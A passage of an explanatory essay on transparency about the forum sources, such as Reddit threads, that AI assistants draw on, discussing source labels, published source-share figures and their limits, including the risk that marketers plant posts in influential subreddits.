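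Without such a label, even a balanced answer is hard to judge. Agrawal and colleagues give a January 2026 example in which ChatGPT described small business owners' views on tax policy. The answer mentioned both support and complaints, but a reader couldn't tell whether that balance came from varied sources or just from the model's tendency to sound fair.

Some readers won't read a label, and many won't know how r/personalfinance differs from r/relationship_advice. Readers also can't tell from a label whether a poster is a marketer posing as an ordinary member. Labels are still probably the easiest of these remedies to introduce, because an assistant that retrieves a thread normally has its address and date.

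### Publishing source shares

Labels describe one answer at a time. To show wider patterns, AI companies could publish how often their assistants retrieve and cite each major site, stating the date, the product and what each percentage is a share of. The figures would be most useful if broken down by type of question. A reader could then see, for example, that the sources for advice on family money had shifted from forums to banks, even if Reddit's overall share had hardly changed.

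The companies already have these records, and regular figures would have shown how much of the drop in Reddit citations in August 2026 was real.

Publishing how much each forum contributes to AI answers would also help marketers. If a company revealed that one small subreddit supplied much of its advice on family loans, lenders would know where to plant their posts. The company could reduce this risk by grouping small communities together or publishing the figures after a delay.

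Researchers would still learn little about values from source shares alone, since a 5% share for Reddit could come mostly from people who would forgive a brother or mostly from people who would sue him. Companies would also have to give researchers a sample of the retrieved posts. Wu and Bodhwani add that anyone who calls a system pluralistic should state which form of pluralism they mean, whose opinions they compared it with, and how they collected those opinions.
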